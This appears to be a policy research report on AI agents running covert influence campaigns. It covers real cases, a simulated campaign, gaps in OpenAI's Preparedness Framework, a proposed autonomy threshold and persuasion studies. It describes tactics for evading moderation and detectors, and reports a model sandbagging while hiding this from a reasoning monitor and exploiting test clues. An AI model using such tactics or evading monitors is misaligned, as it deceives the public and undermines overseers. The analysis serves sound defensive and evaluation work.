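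The Kenyan batches of 50 posts are AI-assisted content. The French and Malaysian operations are closer to centrally managed persona networks. The campaigns reported in The New York Times might qualify as swarms if the agents divided up tasks and learned from the response, but the officials' description doesn't establish that they did. The officials' claim that agents handled every stage could therefore be true even if the agents weren't a swarm in this stricter sense.

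Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that combine people and AI to come before fully autonomous ones. People contribute local knowledge, credibility and strategic judgement, while AI contributes volume, translation and consistent personas. The Iranian opposition network fits this description well, as do the OpenAI cases from 2026, in which people directed the work.

### A simulated campaign with only a goal

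In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can coordinate without a human plan. They simulated a social network similar to X, with 50 agents powered by language models in each simulation. Ten were campaign agents, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 leaned towards the campaign's politics and half against.

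In each of the simulation's 50 rounds, a recommendation system showed every agent some posts, and the agent chose without human guidance whether to write, comment, share or follow. It could consider its memory of earlier rounds and the response to its own posts.

Orlando and colleagues compared three conditions and ran each one three times:

- In the "common goal" condition, campaign agents knew the goal but not who else was working towards it.
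- In "teammate awareness", they also knew which accounts belonged to their teammates.
- In "collective decision-making", they met privately every five rounds, reviewed the results and each proposed three ideas. A separate agent combined the ideas into a ranked list of five strategies for everyone to follow.

The researchers measured how closely the campaign agents worked together and how far their messages spread. Network density, the share of possible links between agents that formed, was 0.74 in the goal-only condition, or about 67 of the 90 possible one-way links among ten agents. The researchers also compared which posts each pair of agents had shared, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical choices).

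| Measure | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Density of links among campaign agents | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Overlap in the posts that campaign agents shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
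| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Even when the agents had only a goal, 82% of the posts they shared came from teammates. Sharing at random would have produced about 18%, because nine of the 49 other accounts belonged to teammates. Telling the agents who their teammates were raised the figure to 96%, and holding meetings did not raise it further. On several measures of cohesion, agents that knew their teammates did nearly as well as agents that planned together.

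The agents in the goal-only condition may have supported each other without working out a joint strategy. They had the same instructions and hashtag, so they wrote similar posts and had reason to like what their unknown teammates wrote. Their posts had a text similarity score of 0.89, compared with 0.62 for ordinary users. An operator may not care whether the agents planned together, because the accounts support each other either way. But ten agents need much less ability to follow similar instructions than to devise a plan together.

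The meetings are better evidence of planning. The agents in the simulation repeatedly settled on tactics that real campaigns use, such as promoting posts that had already done well, keeping to one message and repeating each other's key phrases. They also used information about earlier results to choose what to do next, which the public record doesn't clearly show AI agents doing in real campaigns.

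The effects on the simulated public were smaller. Ordinary users shared campaign posts more often when the agents were better organised, but they didn't comment more, and the audience didn't become more diverse. Users who already leaned towards the campaign picked up the hashtag fastest. Orlando and colleagues point out that using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with the people who promote it.

The simulation leaves out much of what makes a real operation difficult. The researchers created the accounts and set the goal, and no moderators removed accounts during the campaign. The ordinary users were also language models, which may react differently from people. With only three runs per condition, the researchers did not test whether some of the differences, including the rise in hashtag use, were statistically significant. Fifty rounds are also weak evidence of whether agents can keep a campaign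 going for months.

Close coordination could help investigators, because dense clusters of accounts that share the same posts are a familiar sign of an influence operation. Meta says it found the 2026 networks through behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts, and that these methods still work against operations that use AI. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned in The Jerusalem Post that agents can also blend in by looking more like human users. Meta's record doesn't rule this out, because it includes only the networks Meta caught.

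### What AI did at each stage

The table compares the more automated cases with the simulation. It leaves out the choice of aim, which people made every time. "Alleged" marks claims that rest on unnamed officials or disputed documents.

| Case | Source of evidence | Accounts and personas | Content | Posting and replying | Measuring | Adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial network, 2025 | Anthropic | Unclear | AI | AI chose when to act | Unclear | Unclear |
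| GoLaxy | Leaked documents; company denies the claims | AI (alleged) | AI (alleged) | Company's own system (alleged) | Unclear | AI (alleged) |
| Israeli "Mother-Child" network | Meta | People designed the main accounts | AI wrote the mass comments | Automated commenting | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chinese and Iranian campaigns | Unnamed officials | AI (alleged) | AI (alleged) | AI (alleged) | Unclear | Unclear |
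| IntelEye | Unnamed official and the company | Disputed: created by AI or bought | AI | AI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Malaysian network | Anthropic | Unclear | AI | Software built with AI | Software built with AI | People set the targets |
| Bangladeshi network | Anthropic | Unclear | AI | Script on a fixed schedule | Unclear | Unclear |
| Iranian opposition network | Anthropic | AI copied a real activist | AI, with human approval | AI held conversations | Unclear | People updated the instructions |
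| Simulation | Orlando and colleagues | Researchers | AI | AI | AI | AI |

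## What would a threshold based on autonomy measure?

An autonomy threshold would measure how much of an influence operation a model can run before a person has to step in. People chose the aim in every documented campaign, but the work they still had to do after that varied widely.

### Counting decisions instead of changed minds

One reason to measure autonomy is that agents could replace the people an influence operation has to hire. Ludmila Savchuk's quota at the Internet Research Agency came to between 165 and 215 posts and comments per shift. At that rate, a network of 1,000 personas that each published ten items a day would need about 47 to 61 writers every day, plus managers and people to open accounts. If agents can do the same work unattended, the operator no longer has to hire those writers, even if the agents' posts are no more convincing than theirs. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues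 (2025) argue similarly in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that relying on people limits how cheaply an operation can run, how often it can post and how quickly it can try something new, and that AI could relax all these limits.

A test of persuasiveness could miss this change, because models can take over employees' work without writing any better than before. OpenAI's overall persuasion rating stayed at Medium from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, yet about two months after GPT-4.5 came out, Anthropic described the commercial service in which Claude decided when personas should comment, like or share.

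Human involvement is also easier to record than persuasion. To measure persuasion, researchers need to compare participants' opinions before and after a message, and the result depends on the topic, the audience and how long they wait before asking again. The effect of GPT-4o's voice, for example, had almost vanished after a week. Testers can check human involvement against a log of every instruction, approval and repair, so they can agree on whether somebody rewrote the agents' instructions.

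However, a campaign that runs without staff may still fail to attract readers. An autonomy score is a useful warning only if cheaper, longer or more numerous campaigns would do more harm, which depends on how audiences respond.

### The gap in OpenAI's autonomy categories

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework has two Research Categories about autonomy, and an influence campaign that runs itself would probably fall outside both.

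OpenAI defines "Long-range Autonomy" as the ability to carry out a long series of actions sufficient to realise a "High" threat model, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". Version 2 of the framework sets High thresholds only in its three Tracked Categories, which no longer include persuasion. There is therefore no High threat model for an influence campaign to realise, and an agent could run 1,000 personas for a year without showing Long-range Autonomy in OpenAI's sense. If persuasion had kept its High level from 2023, a model that could run a nationwide campaign alone might have qualified.

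The definition mentions social engineering, but only "when needed", as a step in a larger attack. An agent that tricked an engineer into giving up the password to a power company's network could meet it, but one that convinced 100,000 people that their polling stations had closed would not, even though it might have to keep up the deception for much longer.

Even if a campaign did qualify, OpenAI's planned response would not address it. When a model has High or Critical capabilities in a Tracked Category, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that does harm without being told to. An agent running fake accounts for a customer is following instructions, so those safeguards are not designed for it. OpenAI says it will decide how Long-range Autonomy should affect deployment as the category matures.

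"Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" looks more promising at first. It covers a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations. An agent that replaces banned accounts, rents servers and buys phone numbers does something similar. OpenAI also includes models that act on explicit instructions, so such an agent could qualify even if an operator directs it.

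However, the model must also be able to commit "illegal activities that collectively constitute causing severe harm". Posting political opinions under an invented name is often legal, and a campaign that broke election law would still have to meet OpenAI's bar for severe harm. OpenAI also excludes harm that relies on a Tracked Category, so it would treat an agent that hacked real people's accounts as a cybersecurity problem. A persona network that funded itself through enormous fraud might qualify, but because of the fraud rather than the influence operation.

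Both categories come from the "model autonomy" category of 2023. OpenAI said it split that category because AI self-improvement needed different tests, while the threat models for the other two parts were not yet mature. It didn't say it wanted to exclude influence campaigns from either. The gap may be a side effect of removing persuasion and defining long-range autonomy in terms of the categories that remained.

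### Cybersecurity as a template

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are the closest precedent for an influence threshold because they already include end-to-end automation. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI is concerned that automation could greatly increase the volume of attacks, even without making them more sophisticated, and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The labour argument about influence operations is similar, with writers and account managers as the bottleneck.

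One of the two ways to reach Critical is also easy to adapt. The model must be able to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal". If "hardened targets" were changed to "moderated platforms", this would nearly describe an autonomous influence operation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also gives useful examples for the middle tier of cyber offence, including running long, stealthy campaigns and operating consistently enough to avoid discovery.

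The comparison is weaker for judging success. One of OpenAI's cyber tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine used in web browsers. Software checks for 16 signs of progress, the highest being the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. A persona network has no equivalent end point, so testers would have to choose a measure of success, such as the number of accounts still active after a month.

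OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 shows what can follow when a model reaches a threshold of this kind. OpenAI started to tighten security on 7 August without waiting for proof that Astra was Critical (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws from its training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

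OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

By then the company had introduced new safety and security requirements and then, on 28 August, restarted its largest paused training run. It had also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with access for other defenders to follow, and trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's broad release on 3 September, 27 days after the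 first warning.

The threshold therefore affected training, security and customer access within a month, although OpenAI judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. The episode also exposed a weakness in the template. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. Anyone drafting an influence threshold would do better to specify the response at the same time.

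The system card rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biological and chemical capabilities, and below High in AI self-improvement. The framework has no category for rating Astra's ability to run a persona network. OpenAI monitors all tool use by Astra's customers for misaligned behaviour, which would include tool use by an agent that operates fake accounts. But that monitoring is meant to detect actions the model takes without authorisation. In an influence operation the customer has authorised the agent's actions, so OpenAI would have to rely on its separate checks for misuse.

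### Calls for tests and calls for a threshold

Schroeder and colleagues (2025) describe in detail what an autonomous influence operation would need. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The table lists these properties, each with an illustrative check that does not come from the paper.

| Property of a malicious swarm | Possible check |
|---|---|
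| Persistent identities and memory | Reviewers look for contradictions in a persona's posts over a month |
| Coordination towards shared goals, with varied tone and content | Testers compare the personas' wording and the positions they support |
| Real-time adaptation to engagement, platform signals and people's responses | Testers introduce an unexpected event and time the response |
| Minimal human oversight | Testers log every human intervention |
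| Ability to work across platforms | The same personas have to operate on two simulated platforms |

The paper does not specify how much oversight is "minimal", and the word would need a number before anyone could use it as a threshold. Several of the abilities the paper discusses are projections. For example, it suggests that swarms may run millions of small comparisons between versions of a message and spread the most effective ones, much faster than people could. It also predicts that agents will use varied posting times and local slang to evade detectors that look for accounts that behave alike.

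Most of the remedies in the paper are for platforms and governments:

- Platforms would scan continuously for suspicious coordination and submit to public audits. The paper favours making this compulsory, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement that platforms earn money from.
- Users could turn on "AI shields" that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm.
- Platforms would strengthen proof of identity while still letting verified people post anonymously.
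- An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, NGOs and international bodies, would standardise evidence and publish verified reports of incidents.
- Platforms would stop paying for content spread by swarms and publish audited figures on bot traffic, which would make the trade in fake engagement less profitable.

The paper calls for standardised persuasion "stress-tests" from AI developers. These tests are an odd fit with its definition of a swarm, which depends on memory, coordination and lack of oversight. A model could pass a persuasion test and still be able to run thousands of accounts. The paper also doesn't propose a threshold, meaning a score at which a developer would have to add safeguards or delay a release.

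Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to keep tracking persuasion. He asked o3, one of OpenAI's models, to assess the company's reasons for dropping it, and o3 recommended making persuasion at least a Research Category. But the 2023 levels he was defending graded only content. Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on persuasive effect. Anthropic tests whether models can run an influence operation unprompted, but its main safety framework sets no threshold for that test.

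None of these companies or researchers has published an autonomy threshold for influence operations. If someone else has drafted one, it has had no visible effect on the developers' frameworks.

### A worked example

The following test is illustrative, and its results are invented. Testers build a simulated social media platform with a recommendation system, ordinary users played by language models, and moderators who remove suspicious accounts. They could start from the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, but it had only 50 agents and no moderation. Schroeder and colleagues (2025) propose simulations that copy a real platform's network, posting rhythms and recommendation rules, so that defenders can improve their detectors. Developers could use the same kind of simulation to test a model.

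The testers give the model's agents a main message, a budget and the aim of turning users against a trade treaty. The agents run 1,000 personas for 30 days, and people intervene 15 times. That is 30,000 persona-days (one persona active for one day), or 2,000 per intervention. If every persona publishes ten items a day, the network produces 300,000 items in the month. At Savchuk's quota, that would take about 1,400 to 1,800 shifts.

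An intervention is any human input after the start that changes what the agents do, such as rewriting the message, repairing a login or choosing how to answer a journalist. The testers also record how long each one takes, because an eight-hour session would otherwise count the same as a brief one. If the 15 interventions take 20 minutes each, the operation needs five hours of human work in a month.

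The figure of 2,000 assumes that every account survives. If moderators remove 300 personas at the end of day 10, the network runs on 700 for five days while the agents build 200 replacements, then on 900 for the last 15 days. The total is then 10,000 + 3,500 + 13,500 = 27,000 active persona-days, or 1,800 per intervention. If a person had to set up each replacement by hand, there would be 215 interventions and the score would fall to about 126. Including takedowns helps to distinguish agents that can rebuild a network from those that can only operate one.

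Cost shows whether the automation would be worth using. Suppose computing, phone numbers and internet connections cost $5,400, or 20 cents per active persona-day. If human writers earned $50 a shift, their pay would total roughly $70,000 to $90,000, or $2.30 to $3 per persona-day. The agents would cost less than a tenth as much. An agent network that cost more than the writers would not remove the bottleneck, however little supervision it needed.

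On a simple count of interventions, a script that posts the same slogan from 1,000 accounts at fixed hours would score as more autonomous than the agents, because it needs no interventions. The testers therefore add ten events that the operators couldn't plan for. For example, the government changes the treaty, other users accuse several personas of being bots, or the platform introduces a new sign-up check. In this example, the agents handle eight of the ten events without help, while the script can't respond to any.

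The High and Critical lines could then look like this.

| Measure | Example run | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people provide at the start | Aim, message and budget | Aim, message and budget | Aim and budget |
| Active persona-days per intervention | 1,800 | At least 1,000 | No interventions allowed |
| Share of the network active a week after a takedown | 90% | At least 80% | At least 80%, after repeated takedowns by moderators who adapt |
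| Cost compared with human writers | Less than a tenth | At most a quarter | At most a quarter |
| Unexpected events handled without help | 8 of 10 | At least 7 of 10 | At least 9 of 10 |

For a network of 1,000 personas, the High threshold allows about one human intervention a day, so a part-time operator could do work that used to require about fifty writers. This fits OpenAI's general definition of High, a significant increase in an existing risk. To reach Critical, the system has to invent its own strategy and keep operating as moderators learn its habits. That would be closer to a new kind of threat. The example run reaches High but not Critical, because people chose the message and stepped in 15 times.

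The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. Testers could make them less arbitrary by having a human team run the same campaign on the same simulated platform and comparing the results. They would also need to repeat each test, since a model could cross a threshold because of one lucky month.

### Can a simulation measure this?

Simulated users may not react as real people do, which is a serious problem for a persuasion test. This matters less for an autonomy test, because whether agents can keep 1,000 accounts running depends more on the software and the moderators than on what readers believe. But if the agents adapt to how users respond, those responses need to be realistic. The simulated moderators also need to be realistic, which is difficult because platforms don't publish all their detection methods. If the moderators are too lenient, a mediocre model could reach High.

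The test would therefore be more reliable for showing that a model is below the threshold than for showing that it has reached it. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its existing tests can likewise help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't prove that it has. A model that fails on an easy simulated platform probably can't run a network on a real one. If a model succeeds, the developer could move on to a harder test, perhaps with a real platform's detection software. Testing on a live platform would give better evidence, but the agents would be deceiving real people, as IntelEye's did during an election campaign.

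Models may also perform differently in a test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. A developer therefore couldn't count on noticing if Astra hid its abilities by choice, though this isn't evidence that it would, because it was following instructions.

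A model can also find clues to the answers in the simulation itself. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, some interim versions of a model inferred from a variable name that included "single_true" that each problem had one correct answer. On a simulated platform, a similar clue could reveal which accounts belonged to the moderators. These problems affect every capability test, and OpenAI still relies on such tests for hacking and biology.

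OpenAI's measurability criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. A simulated platform could probably measure autonomy well enough to be useful, but it could not show on its own whether autonomy tracks severe harm.

### Lawful marketing tools

A model that can run 1,000 fake people could probably run 1,000 honest accounts for a chain of shops. Both jobs involve writing in different voices, answering strangers and adjusting the message based on the response. Schroeder and colleagues (2025) note that personal AI tools could help people who lack time or find the language difficult take part in public life, provided the tools disclose that they are AI and don't impersonate anyone. They also warn that genuine grassroots movements can look like coordinated swarms because supporters often post in bursts.

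The test can partly separate these uses by including abilities that honest businesses rarely need, such as keeping invented biographies consistent, hiding links between accounts and replacing banned accounts. But a general-purpose agent might learn these abilities while getting better at ordinary work. Models would then cross the threshold by becoming more useful, and the developer would have to restrict harmful uses without blocking legitimate ones.

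Cybersecurity has the same problem. OpenAI warned that its safeguards for Astra might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security and long-running agents. A marketing agent that runs for weeks could face similar interruptions. To guard against influence operations, a developer might ask customers who manage many accounts to verify their identity and show that they control the brands involved. That would be a nuisance for an advertising agency but much less disruptive than delaying the model.

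### Token approvals

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity includes the words "without human intervention". Whether a model meets a capability threshold depends on what it does in the developer's test, so it makes no difference if a customer later has someone click "approve" once a day. That click would matter much more under a law that banned autonomous campaigns or a rule about which incidents companies must report, because an operator could use it to avoid either one.

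Developers could also try to lower their score by adding needless approvals to their own test. In the worked example, 30 extra approvals would triple the number of interventions, if they counted, and reduce the score from 1,800 to 600, below the High line. The definition of an intervention excludes them because a click that changes nothing doesn't count. Testers could check by repeating the run without the approvals. If the agents did just as well, the approvals changed nothing.

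Counting human interventions could also make the system look more capable than it was, because one brief decision, such as dropping a message that is about to expose the network, could save a whole campaign. This is another reason to require the agents to handle unexpected events without help, and to publish the log of interventions along with the score.

### Open-weight models

A threshold in OpenAI's framework would not stop an operator from using another company's open-weight model, as IntelEye did with DeepSeek. If such models can already run persona networks well, delaying a closed model would burden its customers and give the public little protection.

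Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other developers' comparable models that are already available when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If OpenAI tracked autonomous influence operations, the group could conclude that strict limits on OpenAI's model would achieve little. The threshold would matter more if OpenAI planned to release a model's weights, because the test before release would then be its main opportunity to prevent misuse. Under the framework, releasing weights can require a new assessment, and testers should consider what attackers could achieve by training the model further.

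The test would be useful beyond OpenAI. A platform, a university or a government institute could run it on any open-weight model without the developer's permission. If the test showed that a freely available model could keep 1,000 personas going for a month, platforms would know to strengthen their sign-up checks and detection software. They could also use the simulated takedowns to see which methods worked. Testers would have to be careful about what they published, because a list of tactics that survived moderation would also help operators.

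## Do AI-run campaigns change what people believe or do?

Chatbots can change people's political views in conversation, at least for a while. There is much less evidence that covert campaigns change the views of people who never agreed to take part. No published study appears to have measured the effect of a persona network run by AI agents. Researchers have instead run experiments with paid participants, studied a few real operations, and tried covert persuasion on people using a chatbot for everyday tasks.

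### Experiments with paid participants

In the largest set of experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked participants how far they agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's side in the average condition, and those who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

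Some participants read a 200-word message written by the model instead of talking to it. Conversations were more persuasive than messages, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, which implies that a message alone moved people by about 7 points. Most of what a persona network publishes is closer to these messages than to a conversation, and the researchers paid participants to read the messages.

People may hold firmer views about candidates than about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated*, about six minutes of conversation moved Americans nearly four points on a 100-point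 scale. That is less than half the average effect on British policy issues, but more than video advertisements usually achieve. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. According to Nature Asia, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The targets of a covert campaign don't know this, so they may be less guarded, but they also have less reason to pay attention.

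*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can persuade better than skilled people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

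Conversations with AI also led people to give more money to charity. After talking with a model or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI conversations raised the average donation by about 21 pence over a control group, while the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

Most of these effects had faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again. A median of ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. When people who had talked to the AI about Save the Children made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers couldn't detect that they were any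 more generous than the control group.

Comparisons of human and AI persuasion also depend on format. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots shifted opinion on immigration by 0.203 scale points and human advocates by 0.135. But the humans appeared in 30-to-60-second videos, while the chatbots could answer objections. A human in a live chat might have narrowed the gap.

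### Winning by volume of facts

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tried eight sets of instructions, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective set told the model to provide facts and evidence, and it was 27% more persuasive than an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Tailoring mattered much less in these experiments than the number of factual claims, although cheap tailoring was one of the early fears about AI propaganda.

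The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one given the ordinary information prompt. But participants were bad at noticing errors. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether participants thought it had made things up.

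In the 2026 experiments, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, writing replies of nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to a debater's length and speed, with replies of about 55 words after a delay of about 90 seconds, it made about 12 claims per conversation and lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

A covert persona that posts 300 words of statistics within a second will not pass for a real person. An agent that has to write at a human pace may lose most of AI's advantage over experts in persuasion, but it could still argue about as well as a trained debater, in thousands of conversations at once.

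An operator might not need the best model. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among at least 12 replies from a small open-weight model. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, similar to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much these effects shrink outside a survey. The researchers built a chatbot with web search and other familiar features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

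For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved a net 21% of them towards the chatbot's side. The covert campaign would have moved about 1%, too few to distinguish from zero.

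One reason is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. If the covert campaign had no effect on people who never saw the subject mentioned, its average effect on the others was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot had instructions to mention basic income only in passing, at most once in a relevant session, so even the people it reached encountered little persuasion.

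A side experiment supports this explanation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had a similar covert instruction to present social media favourably. This instruction shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work when people are already focused on the subject.

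The experiment is closer to a company slanting its own chatbot than to an influence operation. A persona network can post about a trade treaty all day without waiting for the subject to come up. But its readers are strangers who can scroll past, while these participants had used the chatbot for a month and the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

### Russian accounts and American voters in 2016

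The most detailed evidence on a real persona network concerns the Internet Research Agency, whose staff ran the accounts by hand. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign and collected the posts in their timelines. They counted a user as exposed if a Russian post appeared there, whether or not the user read it.

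Eady and colleagues estimated that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the Russian campaign's posts in the eight months before the election, mostly because ordinary accounts had shared them. But 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures. Self-described strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Trump.

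In the last month of the campaign, respondents received an average of about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, in how polarised they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. They estimated that exposure moved the vote 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

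This makes a large effect unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one. The researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for nearly all the attitude measures, but the covert effect Velez and colleagues measured was about a sixth of that size. The upper end of the interval for votes is also about equal to Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, though Clinton would have needed to win other states too.

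Another weakness is that about 15 respondents, one per cent of the sample, account for most of the exposure in the data. They weren't randomly assigned to see Russian posts, and they may have differed from other users in ways the survey didn't record. The study also covers only Twitter posts. It can't show what effect the company's Facebook and Instagram pages had, or whether the public argument about Russian interference damaged trust in the election, which Eady and colleagues mention as a possible indirect effect.

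### Changing the subject

An operation can succeed without changing anyone's opinion if it changes what people talk about. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren about their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents news stories and spreads them through social media influencers.

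Warren, Linvill and their co-authors followed 11 false stories claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had bought luxuries such as a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Each story had a distinctive word, such as "yacht" or "Cartier", that people had almost never used in connection with Zelenskyy. The researchers could therefore measure what share of the X posts mentioning him included that word before and after the story appeared. In the week after a story's release, an average of about 8% of posts about Zelenskyy were about the story.

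That is a remarkable share for a fabricated story, and Linvill argues that discussion on that scale can influence politicians, who may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe. But the count doesn't show how many people believed the stories, because someone who posted that the yacht was a hoax would also have used the word "yacht". The researchers chose stories that were already well documented, and these may have spread further than most. Influencers planted the stories, so the study isn't evidence about AI agents, although its method would work just as well on a campaign that agents ran.

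### Better production and unknown effects

*Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) examines a propaganda website with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. After adopting it, the site published more disinformation on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, participants found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

This is good evidence that AI let the site expand without making its articles less convincing. But the people surveyed read the articles because researchers asked them to, so the survey can't show how many people found the site on their own or whether publishing more articles persuaded more people.

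Case studies in *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the network analysis company Graphika, show a similar increase in output, with AI helping operators produce campaigns faster and at a larger scale. When generative AI became widely available, researchers had expected it to make influence operations more sophisticated and better at deceiving people, especially around elections.

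In an October 2026 analysis of generative and agentic AI, Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, concludes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns. She says it remains unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion. Her opening examples are about production. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles.

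Agents extend these gains from writing to running accounts, but the companies that investigate these operations also know more about production than about effects. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI improved each operator's speed, scale and depth, all of which could increase without changing anyone's mind.

### From 10 million people to 5,000

For a campaign to have a lasting effect, people have to see its message, pay attention to it, find it more convincing than whatever else they are reading, and remember it. Experiments ensure the first two by paying people to take part, and they usually leave out competing messages.

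Even campaigns that operate openly struggle to get people's attention. In the 2026 American midterm elections, a few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more (Tadepalli, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026). That is 170 to 340 long conversations per 100,000 people targeted. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, gives a similar figure, with only 73 of 8,000 people willing to discuss politics with an AI.

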